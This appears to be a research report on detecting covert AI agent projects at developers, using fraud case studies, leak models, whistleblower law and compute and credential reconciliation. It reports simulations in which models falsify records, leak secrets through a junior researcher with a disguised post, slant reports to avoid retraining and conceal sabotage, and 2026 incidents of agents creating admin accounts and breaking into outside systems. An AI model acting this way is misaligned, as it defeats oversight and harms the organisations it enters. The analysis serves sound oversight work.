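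An accurate measurement may not be enough to expose a deception. Volkswagen explained away the road tests for 17 months because regulators had found a discrepancy but not its cause. Regulators made progress when they threatened to keep the new models off the market. A board or regulator that finds unexplained computing at an AI developer will probably also hear a plausible explanation. It would do better to suspend the work until someone has proved the explanation than to let the work continue while it asks questions.

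Insiders at Volkswagen, Theranos and Wirecard had also raised the alarm years before the public heard anything. A warning alone is weak evidence of fraud, because engineers in honest companies object to things too, and mistaken objections don't end up in court opinions. But a warning is a good reason to make an easy check, and one was available at each of these companies. At Volkswagen, a single road test would have tested the first engineer's claim. The mistake was to let the people accused by the warning decide whether to check it.

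### How far the comparison goes

Four of these companies sold something to the public or reported money that a bank was supposed to hold, so outsiders had evidence against them without knowing it. Anyone with the right equipment could have measured a Volkswagen's exhaust, and a patient with a false result from Theranos could go to another laboratory. An internal agent leaves outsiders no such evidence. They would see only a model that arrived sooner or cost less, which developers often achieve honestly.

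The Uber case is the closest to a hidden agent project because the people whose data was stolen had no way of telling that anyone had taken it, and the hackers had promised to keep quiet. Uber made the payment through an existing programme under a false description, as in Case C. The secret came out after other scandals led to a change of chief executive. If Kalanick had stayed, it might have lasted much longer. A board cannot count on such a change, but it can have somebody new review sensitive projects every year or two.

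One disadvantage of hiding a project at an AI developer is that large models run on expensive computers, and the systems that control them normally record who started a job, which account paid for it and what it connected to. An agent that worked every night would add to these records each time. Volkswagen's cheating software left less of a trail in daily operation because it sat inside the engine's controls and cost almost nothing to run.

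But records only help if someone independent reads them. Volkswagen's software was evidence of the deception, and it was in more than half a million cars, but for years nobody outside the company examined it. The people who keep the records may also destroy them. While Volkswagen's lawyers were preparing an order to preserve documents, some employees deleted files they expected it to cover and asked an outside engineering firm to do the same. Investigators recovered large portions of the deleted material, but by then they knew what to look for.

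Another difference is that the five companies answered to authorities with long-established powers over cars, aircraft, laboratories, consumer data or financial accounts, while a developer with a hidden agent might have broken only a promise to its board. Exposure would then be less likely to lead to a criminal investigation, with its searches and sworn testimony, so outsiders might never learn the full story.

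The hardest problem is that only exposed deceptions can be studied. Suppose that of 100 corporate deceptions, 50 leave evidence with people outside the company and 50 leave it only inside. If 80% of the first kind come to light but only 10% of the second, the public will hear about 40 of the first and 5 of the second. Someone who studied those 45 would find outside evidence in 89% of them and might conclude that deceptions nearly always leave such evidence. In fact only half do, and 45 of the 55 still hidden are of the second kind, which an internal agent would resemble. These numbers are invented, but the bias is real and also affects surveys of how companies detect fraud.

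The same bias makes the times in the table understate how long deceptions last. A deception that began in 2015 and is still secret has already lasted longer than any of the five, but no table can include it. Tax authorities audit some returns at random, which gives them an estimate of cheating that doesn't depend on anyone becoming suspicious. Regulators could look for hidden agents in the same way, by inspecting internal AI projects at random. Even a few inspections would give them their first estimate of how often developers' descriptions are wrong, provided the inspectors chose projects from computing records rather than from a list the developer wrote.

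## Who would know, and whether they would speak

In all five corporate cases, some employees knew facts that contradicted what their company was telling outsiders. A hidden agent project would have such people too, but perhaps fewer than you'd expect from the size of the team, because to expose the project, someone would have to know both that the agent exists and that the company has told its board, safety reviewers or regulator something different.

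In the opening example, six engineers know about the agent, and the directors know only what the chief executive told them. If he ordered the loop himself (Case B), he could be the only person who knows both about the agent and what the directors were told. The engineers might discuss the agent openly and still see nothing to report, because they assume the directors approved it. A developer could help them notice the discrepancy by giving all staff a short statement of what it has told its directors and regulators about its agents. An engineer who read "we run no autonomous agents" would know that this was false.

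### How frauds come to light

The best statistics on how concealed wrongdoing is exposed come from fraud cases. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) is a professional body whose members investigate fraud, mostly for employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15% and managers' reviews 13%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds.

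The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The median was 8 months when an ordinary employee was responsible and 23 months when an owner or executive was. Executives can override controls, and their staff have more to lose by accusing them, so a covert AI project run by an executive would probably also go undetected longer than one run by an unsanctioned team of the same size.

These were frauds against the employer, such as false invoices and stolen stock, which most employers want to catch. Executives who hide an agent, by contrast, may believe they are helping the company. Customers and suppliers also provided almost a third of the tips, but an internal agent has no customers who could report it.

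*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) offers a closer comparison: companies that allegedly deceived their investors. It covers 216 cases from shareholder lawsuits against large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and draws on a search of about 800 news articles per case to identify who set off the exposure. In about 30% of cases the company revealed the problem itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Uber's disclosure under its new chief executive fits this pattern.

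In the other 152 cases, employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than any other group. Industry regulators and the media each exposed 13%, auditors about 10%, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%. The figure for employees may be too low, because Dyck and colleagues credited a newspaper with the discovery if its article mentioned no source, and an employee could have tipped off the reporter.

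Several of these groups would have little chance of finding an internal agent. Investors and analysts rely largely on published accounts, and industry regulators often found frauds while using inspection powers that nobody has over AI developers. The remaining groups are mainly employees and the reporters they talk to.

### How much stays hidden

Both collections contain only frauds that somebody found. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated how many went undetected by studying the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001. Andersen's clients, about a fifth of large listed American companies, had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old frauds. Reporters and investors were also suspicious of these companies.

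The method assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. If so, and more fraud was found among them, similar fraud at other companies went undiscovered. Suppose investigators found fraud at 3% of Andersen's former clients but only 1% of other companies. Ordinary scrutiny would then catch at most one fraud in three, since even the closer scrutiny of Andersen's former clients could have missed some.

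The best estimate of a fraud's chance of exposure was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. The frauds were alleged, and companies had settled most of the cases out of court, so some of the allegations may have been mistaken. If hidden agent projects also had a one-in-three chance of exposure, the lack of any public report should lower a 10% suspicion that one exists to only about 7%. Their chance of exposure is probably lower, because a company that falsifies its accounts has to publish figures that outsiders can check.

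### A model of leaks

The chance of exposure should also depend on how many people know the secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model of this to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. In a simplified form, the chance L that a secret has come out after t years is

L = 1 − exp(−pNt)

where N is the number of people who know it and p is the yearly chance that any one of them exposes it, deliberately or by accident. Ten people keeping a secret for 30 years run the same risk as 300 people keeping it for one year.

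(Grimes used 1 − (1 − p)^N in place of pN. The two are almost equal when pN is small, but his version can never exceed one expected leak a year. It would give a secret known to millions of people a 37% chance of surviving its first year.)

Google's Dragonfly project gives a rough value for p. About 300 people worked on it, and it stayed secret for some 18 months. If half of all such projects would leak within that time, then 0.5 = 1 − exp(−p × 300 × 1.5), so p is ln 2 ÷ 450, or about 0.0015, which gives each insider roughly a 1 in 650 chance of exposing the project in any year. At that rate, a team of 300 would have a 60% chance of exposure within two years. A team of ten would have a 3% chance over the same period and would take 45 years to reach 50%.

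Grimes estimated p from other secrets that came out, including the US National Security Agency's (NSA) mass surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed, and unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory. With his values, the same formula gives much lower chances.

| Source of p | Yearly chance per insider | 300 people, two years | 10 people, two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragonfly | 0.0015 | 60% | 3% |
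| FBI laboratory | 0.000245 | 14% | 0.5% |
| NSA surveillance | 0.0000041 | 0.2% | 0.008% |

Much of the difference comes from how Grimes counted insiders. He wanted the lowest plausible value of p, so for the NSA he used its entire staff of 30,000, although he thought far fewer knew about the programme. But even with the highest value in the table, a team of ten would probably keep its secret for decades.

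The Dragonfly value is probably too high, because only projects that leaked can be used to calculate it. Suppose Dragonfly was the only one of ten similar projects to leak, and each had 300 people for 18 months. One leak in 4,500 person-years gives a p of about 0.0002, and the chance of a leak within two years from a team of 300 falls from 60% to about 12%. Grimes accepted that using exposed cases might bias p upward, but thought his cautious assumptions more than made up for it. *Do conspiracies tend to fail?*, a philosophical critique, calls his study "seriously flawed" and points out that it is hard to know how many conspiracies succeed.

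Another error has the opposite effect and makes p too low. Dragonfly's 300 people did not all know about the project for the full 18 months, so it leaked after fewer than 450 person-years. The estimate also rests on a single leak, so even without any bias, a 90% confidence interval for the 60% figure would run from about 7% to 98%.

*Correction* (Grimes, 2016), published five weeks after his first paper, fixed how that paper treated secrets whose number of insiders changes. The risk has to be added up period by period. With the Dragonfly value, a project that has 10 people in its first year and 300 in its second has a 38% chance of exposure by the end of the second year. The original equation also allowed the chance of exposure to fall as insiders died, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again.

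The model still assumes that leaks are independent events. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper that uses the model, states this assumption explicitly. But members of a team are not independent, because they have the same manager and often own shares in the same company, and a leader who chooses people for their discretion does so for the whole team. Suppose nobody on half of all teams would ever talk, while on the other half p is double the Dragonfly value. The average p stays the same, but the chance of a leak within two years from a team of 300 falls from 60% to 42%.

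Which kind of team a project has probably depends heavily on incentives. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members have little to lose and much to gain by revealing it. By that test, most employees have little incentive to speak.

### What speaking up costs

In the 2009 study, 45% of the employees who exposed a fraud did not identify themselves. Of those named, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Many said they would not do it again. These employees had decided that speaking was worth it, so those who stayed silent may have expected worse.

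Money appeared to make employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, Americans who reveal a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of the money it recovers. Such cases are common in healthcare, where employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect. This is discouraging for AI, because new laws protect whistleblowers, but exposing a hidden agent would rarely lead to recovered money they could share.

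OpenAI's staff had both money and contracts to worry about. In July 2024 its non-disclosure agreements became a public controversy after insiders complained to the SEC. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, published by Transformer in late 2025, says the agreements appeared to require staff to seek permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to prevent such disclosures, and it published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. A clause like this can silence people even if no court would enforce it, because employees must decide whether to speak before a court has ruled.

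Transformer criticised the published policy for giving few specific guarantees. OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and those who leave may lose valuable future payouts. Reports went through the legal team, which would have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute. Sending reports to the legal team may work for an unsanctioned team (Case A), which the company's lawyers would want to stop. But if executives run the project, a report about it could go straight to people who work for them.

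Anthropic was preparing to publish its own policy at the time. The AI Whistleblowing Initiative, a campaign group, wanted companies to also publish the number and outcomes of the reports they receive. Those figures would also be useful to directors, because a year without reports at a company with thousands of staff might mean that it is well run or that employees don't trust the reporting channel. One AI company, which the group did not name, responded to its campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

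California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Transformer notes that an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly.

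The engineers in the example work on training costs, so they would probably not qualify. They could rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected lawbreaking. But a false statement to the company's board about its agents may not break any law that an engineer could identify.

SB 53 could help more through the reporting channel it requires. Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person. A safety reviewer who suspected the chief executive could therefore reach the rest of the board without going through the chief executive.

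In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive also covers contractors and former employees, and lets them go directly to a regulator. It has the same limitation as the Californian laws, since a company can break a promise to its directors without breaching the Act.

### Warnings that nobody acts on

In the ACFE's cases, whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel most often went first to their direct supervisor (32% of cases). That supervisor may be running the project if it is unsanctioned, or may have orders to protect it if executives are behind it.

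Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI laboratory's problems, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997. They ignored him, and the scandal became public only in 1998. Supervisors at Volkswagen and Theranos also dismissed warnings that turned out to be right. In the leak model, p must therefore include the chance that somebody acts on what an insider says. If one insider in 50 speaks up each year and recipients follow up one warning in ten, p is 0.002.

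Even after a fraud is confirmed, the board may not hear about it. ACFE reports that organisations alerted their board of directors in 25% of cases. Not telling the board is reasonable when a clerk has stolen $5,000, but a company that wants its directors to hear about a hidden agent therefore needs an explicit rule.

Formal reporting channels seem to help. Frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with a hotline and 17 months at those without one, although organisations with a hotline probably have better controls in general. Warnings about agents should go to someone outside the project's chain of command, such as the board's safety committee. The committee should have to make at least one check of its own before it closes a report.

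### When agents do the work

An AI developer can also reduce the number of human witnesses by giving their work to agents. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a study on Anthropic's alignment blog, notes that AI research increasingly relies on models as autonomous coding and research agents. If agents reduced the number of people a hidden project needed from 30 to three, its chance of exposure over two years would fall from about 9% to 1%, using the Dragonfly value of p.

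The remaining three may also be less likely to talk than the 27 who are no longer needed. A project's leaders would probably first replace testers, analysts and assistants, who have less at stake in its success than its founders do. But each of the three would understand more of the project, so they could not say they had seen only a harmless part of it.

Agents can also help with concealment. In one simulation, Lynch and colleagues put models on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000. In one run, GPT-5.5 replaced the line recording the payment with a vague reserve after Marcus told it the line was outdated. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes to show that the directors had approved the payment. GPT-5.5 tampered with the company's records in 13 of 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 in all 20 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one.

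The researchers searched for situations that produced such failures, so these rates do not show how often models would tamper with real records. A human assistant who changed the file would remember doing it and could later tell an investigator, but Marcus could delete the agent's session, which would leave no witness unless the system kept a copy elsewhere.

### Would a model report the concealment?

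In another simulation, which Anthropic published in July 2026, a model did try to expose its employer. Claude Opus 4.5 played "Atlas", an assistant on a fictional Anthropic safety team, and was told to be helpful and honest and to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". Another AI model played its colleagues and was told never to suggest telling outsiders.

In the story, Anthropic was about to announce that a new model could resist many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with examples of a model obeying harmful requests. The company claimed the model withstood 150 examples, but Atlas found an older test in which the model had failed at 15. Atlas refused to help move the old results into a colleague's private archive and reported the problem to the team's leader and then to the chief executive, who replied that he had seen the evidence and was going ahead. The transcripts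 named him as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's real chief executive, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026).

Atlas accepted the decision until the new model launched, the colleague resigned and the folder with the old results disappeared. It then tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. Atlas gave the evidence to Jenny, a nervous junior researcher, and told her that a human could post in a channel shared with other AI companies. When she asked for help, it drafted a question that would look like ordinary curiosity about methods, and she posted it.

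Lynch and colleagues then ran a version of the scenario 20 times on each of 13 models. They counted only runs in which the model itself sent confidential information outside without permission. Claude Opus 4.7 did so three times, six models once each, and the other six never, for a total of 9 runs out of 260, or about 3%. The researchers left out cases like Jenny's, in which a person made the disclosure with the model's help, because they had no reliable way to score them automatically.

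The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* had already reported autonomous whistleblowing in Anthropic's tests of an earlier model. But there are good reasons not to rely on such whistleblowing. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that researchers can set up such scenarios to get a particular outcome, and that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to present AI models as dangerous. The researchers themselves warn that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

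Developers also do not want their models to report wrongdoing on their own. OpenAI's published rules forbid a model from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality (e.g., whistleblowing, vigilantism)". Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should raise concerns or decline to continue instead of taking drastic action alone. Such rules are sensible because a model that misreads a file could expose private information or accuse an innocent person. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, thought that Atlas had acted ethically but asked, "who is accountable for what Claude just did?"

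Atlas also had unusually good evidence of the deception, because the scenario gave it the old test results, the company's public claim and access to staff messages. The agent in the opening example sees a code repository and a cloud account, and nobody has told it what the directors believe. The project's leaders also write the agent's instructions and could choose a model that complies with any request.

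A developer could authorise its models to send concerns to the safety reviewers or the board's committee, which would provide some of the benefit without the leaks. In many of the runs without a leak, models still complained inside the company, so they might use such a channel fairly readily. False alarms would take up reviewers' time but would not put confidential files on the internet. To switch the channel off, executives would have to involve another witness, as they would with automatic notices about access.

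Reviewers would still need to treat a model's account with caution. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model had followed its instructions, using transcripts in which it had plainly refused on ethical grounds. When the prompt stated that an honest answer would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly in 74% of cases. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the rate was 3%. A model might similarly slant its report on a hidden project if the project's aims matched its values.

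Investigators can also question the agent. In another of the simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled part of a training experiment and left this out of its summary. It admitted what it had done when the project's leader asked whether the summary omitted any changes. In related tests, it lied when asked. An agent's confession would be a useful lead, but investigators could put little trust in a denial unless they could check it against records that neither the agent nor its operators could alter.

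## The records an agent project leaves, and how they could be matched

An autonomous agent needs a trained model, computers, logins and money, and at a large developer a different team usually manages each. People who hide an agent project therefore leave records with colleagues who have no part in it. Most of these records look like those of ordinary work, so an investigator learns little from any one and has to compare several.

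### From model weights to a running agent

A team that wants to turn one of its company's models into an agent first needs the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The storage system logs which account copied them and when.

The team then trains the model on multi-step tasks, such as repairing a program. A grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make successful sequences of actions more likely. Training occupies accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for days or weeks. A scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, records who started each job, how many chips it used and which project paid.

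Each attempt takes place in a training environment, a simulated workplace with a task, some tools and a way to score the outcome. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company gave each training or test run its own isolated computer, with a command line, a web browser and a way to install software, and controlled its network access separately. In one training task in May 2026, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet. If a company builds its own environments, it has the code and a record of the staff hours. If it buys them, the seller keeps copies of the contract and invoices that nobody on the project can edit.

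Next the engineers write the scaffold, which is the software that connects the model to its tools, and they give the agent credentials such as passwords and access keys. Once the agent runs continuously, it adds to the computing bill every night and to the history of every system it changes.

| Step | Resource used | Record made | Who usually keeps it | Would a tool project leave it too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
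| Getting the weights | A copy of the model | Storage and permission logs | Security team | Yes |
| Training on multi-step tasks | Many accelerators for days or weeks | Scheduler entries, saved versions of the model | Computing team | Yes, though usually with shorter tasks |
| Training environments | Engineers' time or a supplier's fee | Code, contracts, invoices | Engineering, finance, the supplier | Sometimes, for example to teach a chatbot to write code |
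| Scaffold | A few engineers | Code changes and reviews | Managers of the code repository | Yes, but without the loop |
| Credentials and network access | Logins, keys, a budget | Access grants, network logs | Security team | Often to read, rarely to change things |
| Continuous running | Accelerators, cloud services | Model requests, bills, changes in other systems | Computing team, finance, owners of those systems | Requests and bills, but not the changes |

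The six engineers in the opening example would leave fewer traces than this, because they put a loop around a model that could already use tools. They trained nothing and bought no environments. They might have sent their requests to the company's ordinary internal model service without touching the weights. An investigator who looked only for unusual training runs would miss them.

But their agent did need a login to the code repository and a cloud account, and a system that only answers questions needs neither. Permission to change things is probably the best single sign of an agent. Approved agents have it too, so the company also needs a list of them to tell which agents are hidden.

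### Registers of models and agents

A model register would list every version of every model the company keeps, along with where its copies are, who may load them and which earlier model it came from. It would also record a fingerprint for each version, a short code calculated from the weights. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so an unlisted fingerprint would mean an unlisted version. Training runs save new versions all the time, so the register would be out of date within hours unless software added them automatically.

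An agent register would list working systems. Each entry would name the model, scaffold, credentials, owner and purpose, and state whether a person approves the agent's actions. The company needs both registers because the same weights can run behind a chat window or in an agent loop. The engineers' model would be correctly described in the model register, but their agent would be missing from the agent register.

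OpenAI's experience in July 2026 suggests that even a list of models is hard to keep complete. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI tried to shut down the family of research models that had done most of the break-in. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using those models had stopped, but on 29 July OpenAI shut down one more version, which had been handling little traffic. The company was searching hard, under public scrutiny, and nobody there is known to have wanted to keep that version running. A lightly used agent that somebody wanted to keep would probably be harder to find.

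Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a goal of having central records of all the company's critical AI development by 1 January 2027. Anthropic calls this "eyes on everything" and plans to have AI search the records for worrying behaviour by both people and models. An agent register would fit well among these records. Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights. Such a check makes it harder to substitute an unlisted model for a listed one, but it would not have caught the engineers, because their agent ran on a listed model and its outputs would have passed. Anthropic also now digitally signs all the text passing to and from its models internally, and the signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless fault.

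Much of the paperwork for an agent register could come from system cards, documents on a system's capabilities and safety measures, which Stix and colleagues want developers to write before they use a system internally. But some systems will be running before their reviews are finished. Under a goal described in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) and retired in October, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could let staff use a new model temporarily before its alignment audit was complete, and usually would. The staff then had to finish the audit and ask for approval again within "a reasonable period of time". A register should give every temporary approval an expiry date, because otherwise a project could run on one for years.

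### Five comparisons

Reconciliation means comparing two independently kept records of the same activity and explaining every difference. Bookkeepers do it when they compare a company's cash book with its bank statement. Five comparisons would cover most of an agent project.

The broadest comparison is between hardware use and the scheduler's records. Accelerators have counters that measure how busy they are. If the counters add up to 1,000 hours of work and the scheduler assigned only 900, something ran for 100 hours that the scheduler did not assign. It may have been a repair test or a crashed job that never fully stopped.

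The developer can then compare jobs with approved projects. Each job should belong to a project that somebody authorised, and the project's description should cover what the job does. This comparison can find work charged to a project that has already ended. It doesn't find a covert agent that engineers run inside an approved project, unless somebody looks at what the job is doing.

Comparing running models with the model register exposes unlisted versions, and a similar comparison exposes unlisted agents. To do this, the developer has to know which model each job has loaded, and it shouldn't rely on a project leader alone for that information.

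Each credential also needs a named owner who still works at the company and confirms that the login is necessary. In OpenAI's July incident, many research jobs shared one credential, so responders could not use it to tell which agent had done what. Agents gave themselves two administrator accounts on 26 June, and responders found evidence of an unauthorised account on 5 July. After a second breakout, responders removed 22 more administrator accounts that agents had created. If staff had compared new accounts with a list of owners every day, they could have found the first two by 27 June.

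Finally, the finance department can compare spending with its stated purpose. The engineers' $50,000 a month is a small sum at a large developer, but it would be a strange amount to spend on "cloud services for documentation". This comparison also covers computing that a team rents from another company, which doesn't appear in the developer's own scheduler.

The comparisons only help if somebody follows up the differences. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay based on public materials, argues that internal use of AI is largely unmonitored and that developers should at least log all internal use of their most capable models, analyse the logs and follow up anything worrying. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of what models write as they reason. Before the July incident, that monitoring focused more on agents that helped staff write code than on research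 jobs, where a team building an agent would probably work.

### A hypothetical fleet of 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a developer has 100,000 accelerators, and a hidden team uses 2,000 of them for 60 days to train an agent. The team uses 2,000 × 60 × 24 = 2.88 million accelerator-hours, which is 2% of the 144 million available across the fleet over those 60 days.

Whether anyone notices the hidden run depends on how much computing the company usually can't explain. If mislabelled experiments and crashed jobs leave 5% unexplained in an ordinary month, the run could be mistaken for more of the same. If only 1% is usually unexplained, the run would triple that share to about 3%, and somebody would ask why.

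A company with 5% unexplained could still catch the run if that figure was steady. Suppose it varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and each day's variation is independent. The difference between the averages for the 60 days of the run and the 60 days before it would then have a standard error of 2 × √(2/60), or about 0.37 points. A rise of 2 points is more than five times that, too much to be chance. But real variation isn't independent, because a mislabelled experiment can go on for weeks, so the true standard error would be larger. The comparison also fails if the earlier 60 days already included hidden work.

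The agent is much harder to detect after training. It then runs on 500 accelerators, or 0.5% of capacity, which could go unnoticed at either company. In the statistical comparison, a rise of 0.5 points is only about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. At an assumed $2 per accelerator-hour, the six engineers' $50,000 a month would pay for only about 35 accelerators running continuously, or 0.035% of the fleet.

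Normal use may also change too fast to serve as a baseline. In July, Transformer reported that the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. A hidden agent's use would not stand out against growth like that.

The developer therefore has to match its computing records with its access and credential records. Suppose 3,000 jobs are running on an ordinary night, and 600 of them use one of the company's most capable models. Of those 600, 90 have credentials that can change code or spend money, and 75 are in the agent register. That leaves 15 unregistered jobs to check in the morning. The hidden agent is among them whether it uses 500 accelerators or 35.

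Most of the 15 will be legitimate agents that somebody forgot to register. A reviewer who sees the same harmless ones every day may stop looking carefully, so the company should make the owners register these agents or switch them off. The method also depends on each agent having its own login. If the engineers ran their loop on a laptop and used a colleague's password, the computing records would show only requests to the model service, and the reviewer would have to match the times of those requests with changes in the code repository.

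### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computers without permission, mostly during tests. These incidents give some idea of how quickly developers notice agents doing things nobody approved. They were not covert agent projects, since nobody has shown that any employee was hiding the incidents.

At OpenAI, agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal system on 12 May. By about 26 May, a team had seen some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. Responders traced a security alert on 27 June to a cybersecurity test and the agents' messages, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline, but the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about the agents' message board or understand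 its importance. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, OpenAI's staff realised only after this disclosure that their agents had broken out a second time. A third alert on 19 July led them to files the agents had stored outside the company, which contained Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. By comparing their records, the two companies connected their investigations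 within a day.

The Australian case took longer. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got unauthorised access to files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI found out in mid-August, when the Hugging Face incident led it to review older training and tests. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a little-known site's summary of press reports and OpenAI's own account. OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the access and nearly four more to report it. It said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Jose and Thomas (2026) reported in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the government's systems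 had not detected the access either.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency (2026). Anthropic blamed a contractor's misconfiguration. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during tests in May, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, and Google confirmed this in September.

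| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Messages from 12 May, break-in 11–13 July | First signs about 26 May, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | Government on 10 September, public on 24 September |
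| Anthropic's tests | From April | Not at first | 30 July |
| Google's tests | May | Unclear | September |

In both OpenAI cases, the company had useful records long before it understood them, and it later reconstructed events from April and May to the minute. Better logging might have helped, but most of the delay occurred because people didn't read the records or didn't see why they mattered. Nobody found the Medicare access until an unrelated incident gave OpenAI a reason to look. A hidden project whose records seemed ordinary could go unnoticed for as long, or longer.

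Deliberate hiding would probably add to the delay. On 27 June the responders had correctly identified the test and the agents' messages but let the test continue, even though nobody was misleading them. If a project leader had assured them that the activity was part of an approved experiment, they would have had even less reason to stop it.

These delays are a poor estimate of how long a project could stay hidden. The incidents were short, whereas a year-long project would be easier to detect in some ways because it produces new records every night and needs contracts, budgets and colleagues. In other ways it would be harder to detect. OpenAI's agents set off alarms because they were attacking computer systems, but an agent using properly issued logins would set off none. For Anthropic and Google, the dates show when the public found out, which may have been well after the staff did.

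OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but the company expanded that monitoring after learning what had happened.

The same checks would help against agents that act without any human's knowledge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. A rogue deployment and a hidden project would both appear as an unregistered agent with credentials that nobody admits to owning, but a hidden project has people who can explain the evidence away.

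### Unsanctioned teams and false descriptions

Reconciliation works best against an unsanctioned team (Case A). On their own, the six engineers could not alter the security, finance and computing teams' records. They could charge the agent's $50,000 to their approved project, where it might not look unusual. But the agent would be missing from the register, so the join would find it on the first night.

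If they had given the agent one engineer's own login to avoid this, the repository would show him changing code at three in the morning, night after night, even while he was on holiday. He might have an explanation, such as a script that runs on a timer, but a reviewer could ask to see the script.

The engineers could hide the agent better by registering it under a harmless description, which would make it a Case C. The project would then have an owner, a budget and an entry in the register, so comparing the lists would find no mismatch. The reviewer has to compare the description with what the agent does. Totals would not be enough, as the Google employees who counted Dragonfly's code changes found.

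Each entry in the register should state whether the agent can change code, spend money or start training runs, and whether a person approves each action, because a description such as "evaluation infrastructure" is too vague to compare with anything. A reviewer can check most of these answers against the agent's credentials, and can check the claim about approval by comparing the agent's actions with the approval log. An entry that says a person approves each action is false if the agent took 9,000 actions in a night and the log contains 40 approvals. If the log contains 9,000 approvals, two seconds apart for five hours, somebody probably automated them, since nobody can review changes to training code that fast.

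### When executives control both records

Executives running the project (Case B) could order the security team to leave the agent out of the register and tell the finance department to list its cost under general research. Executives who control both records in a comparison can make them agree. The reviewer would then find no differences, which would look better than the results at an honest company, where staff usually forget to register something. Wirecard's false bank documents similarly agreed with its accounts.

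Records kept outside the company, such as a cloud provider's invoices or an electricity supplier's meter readings, are harder to falsify. But they measure totals, which aren't detailed enough to identify a small agent like the finished one in the example, which uses half a percent of the fleet. The provider may know that certain machines were busy without knowing that they were running an agent. Credential and access logs would identify the agent, but executives usually control them.

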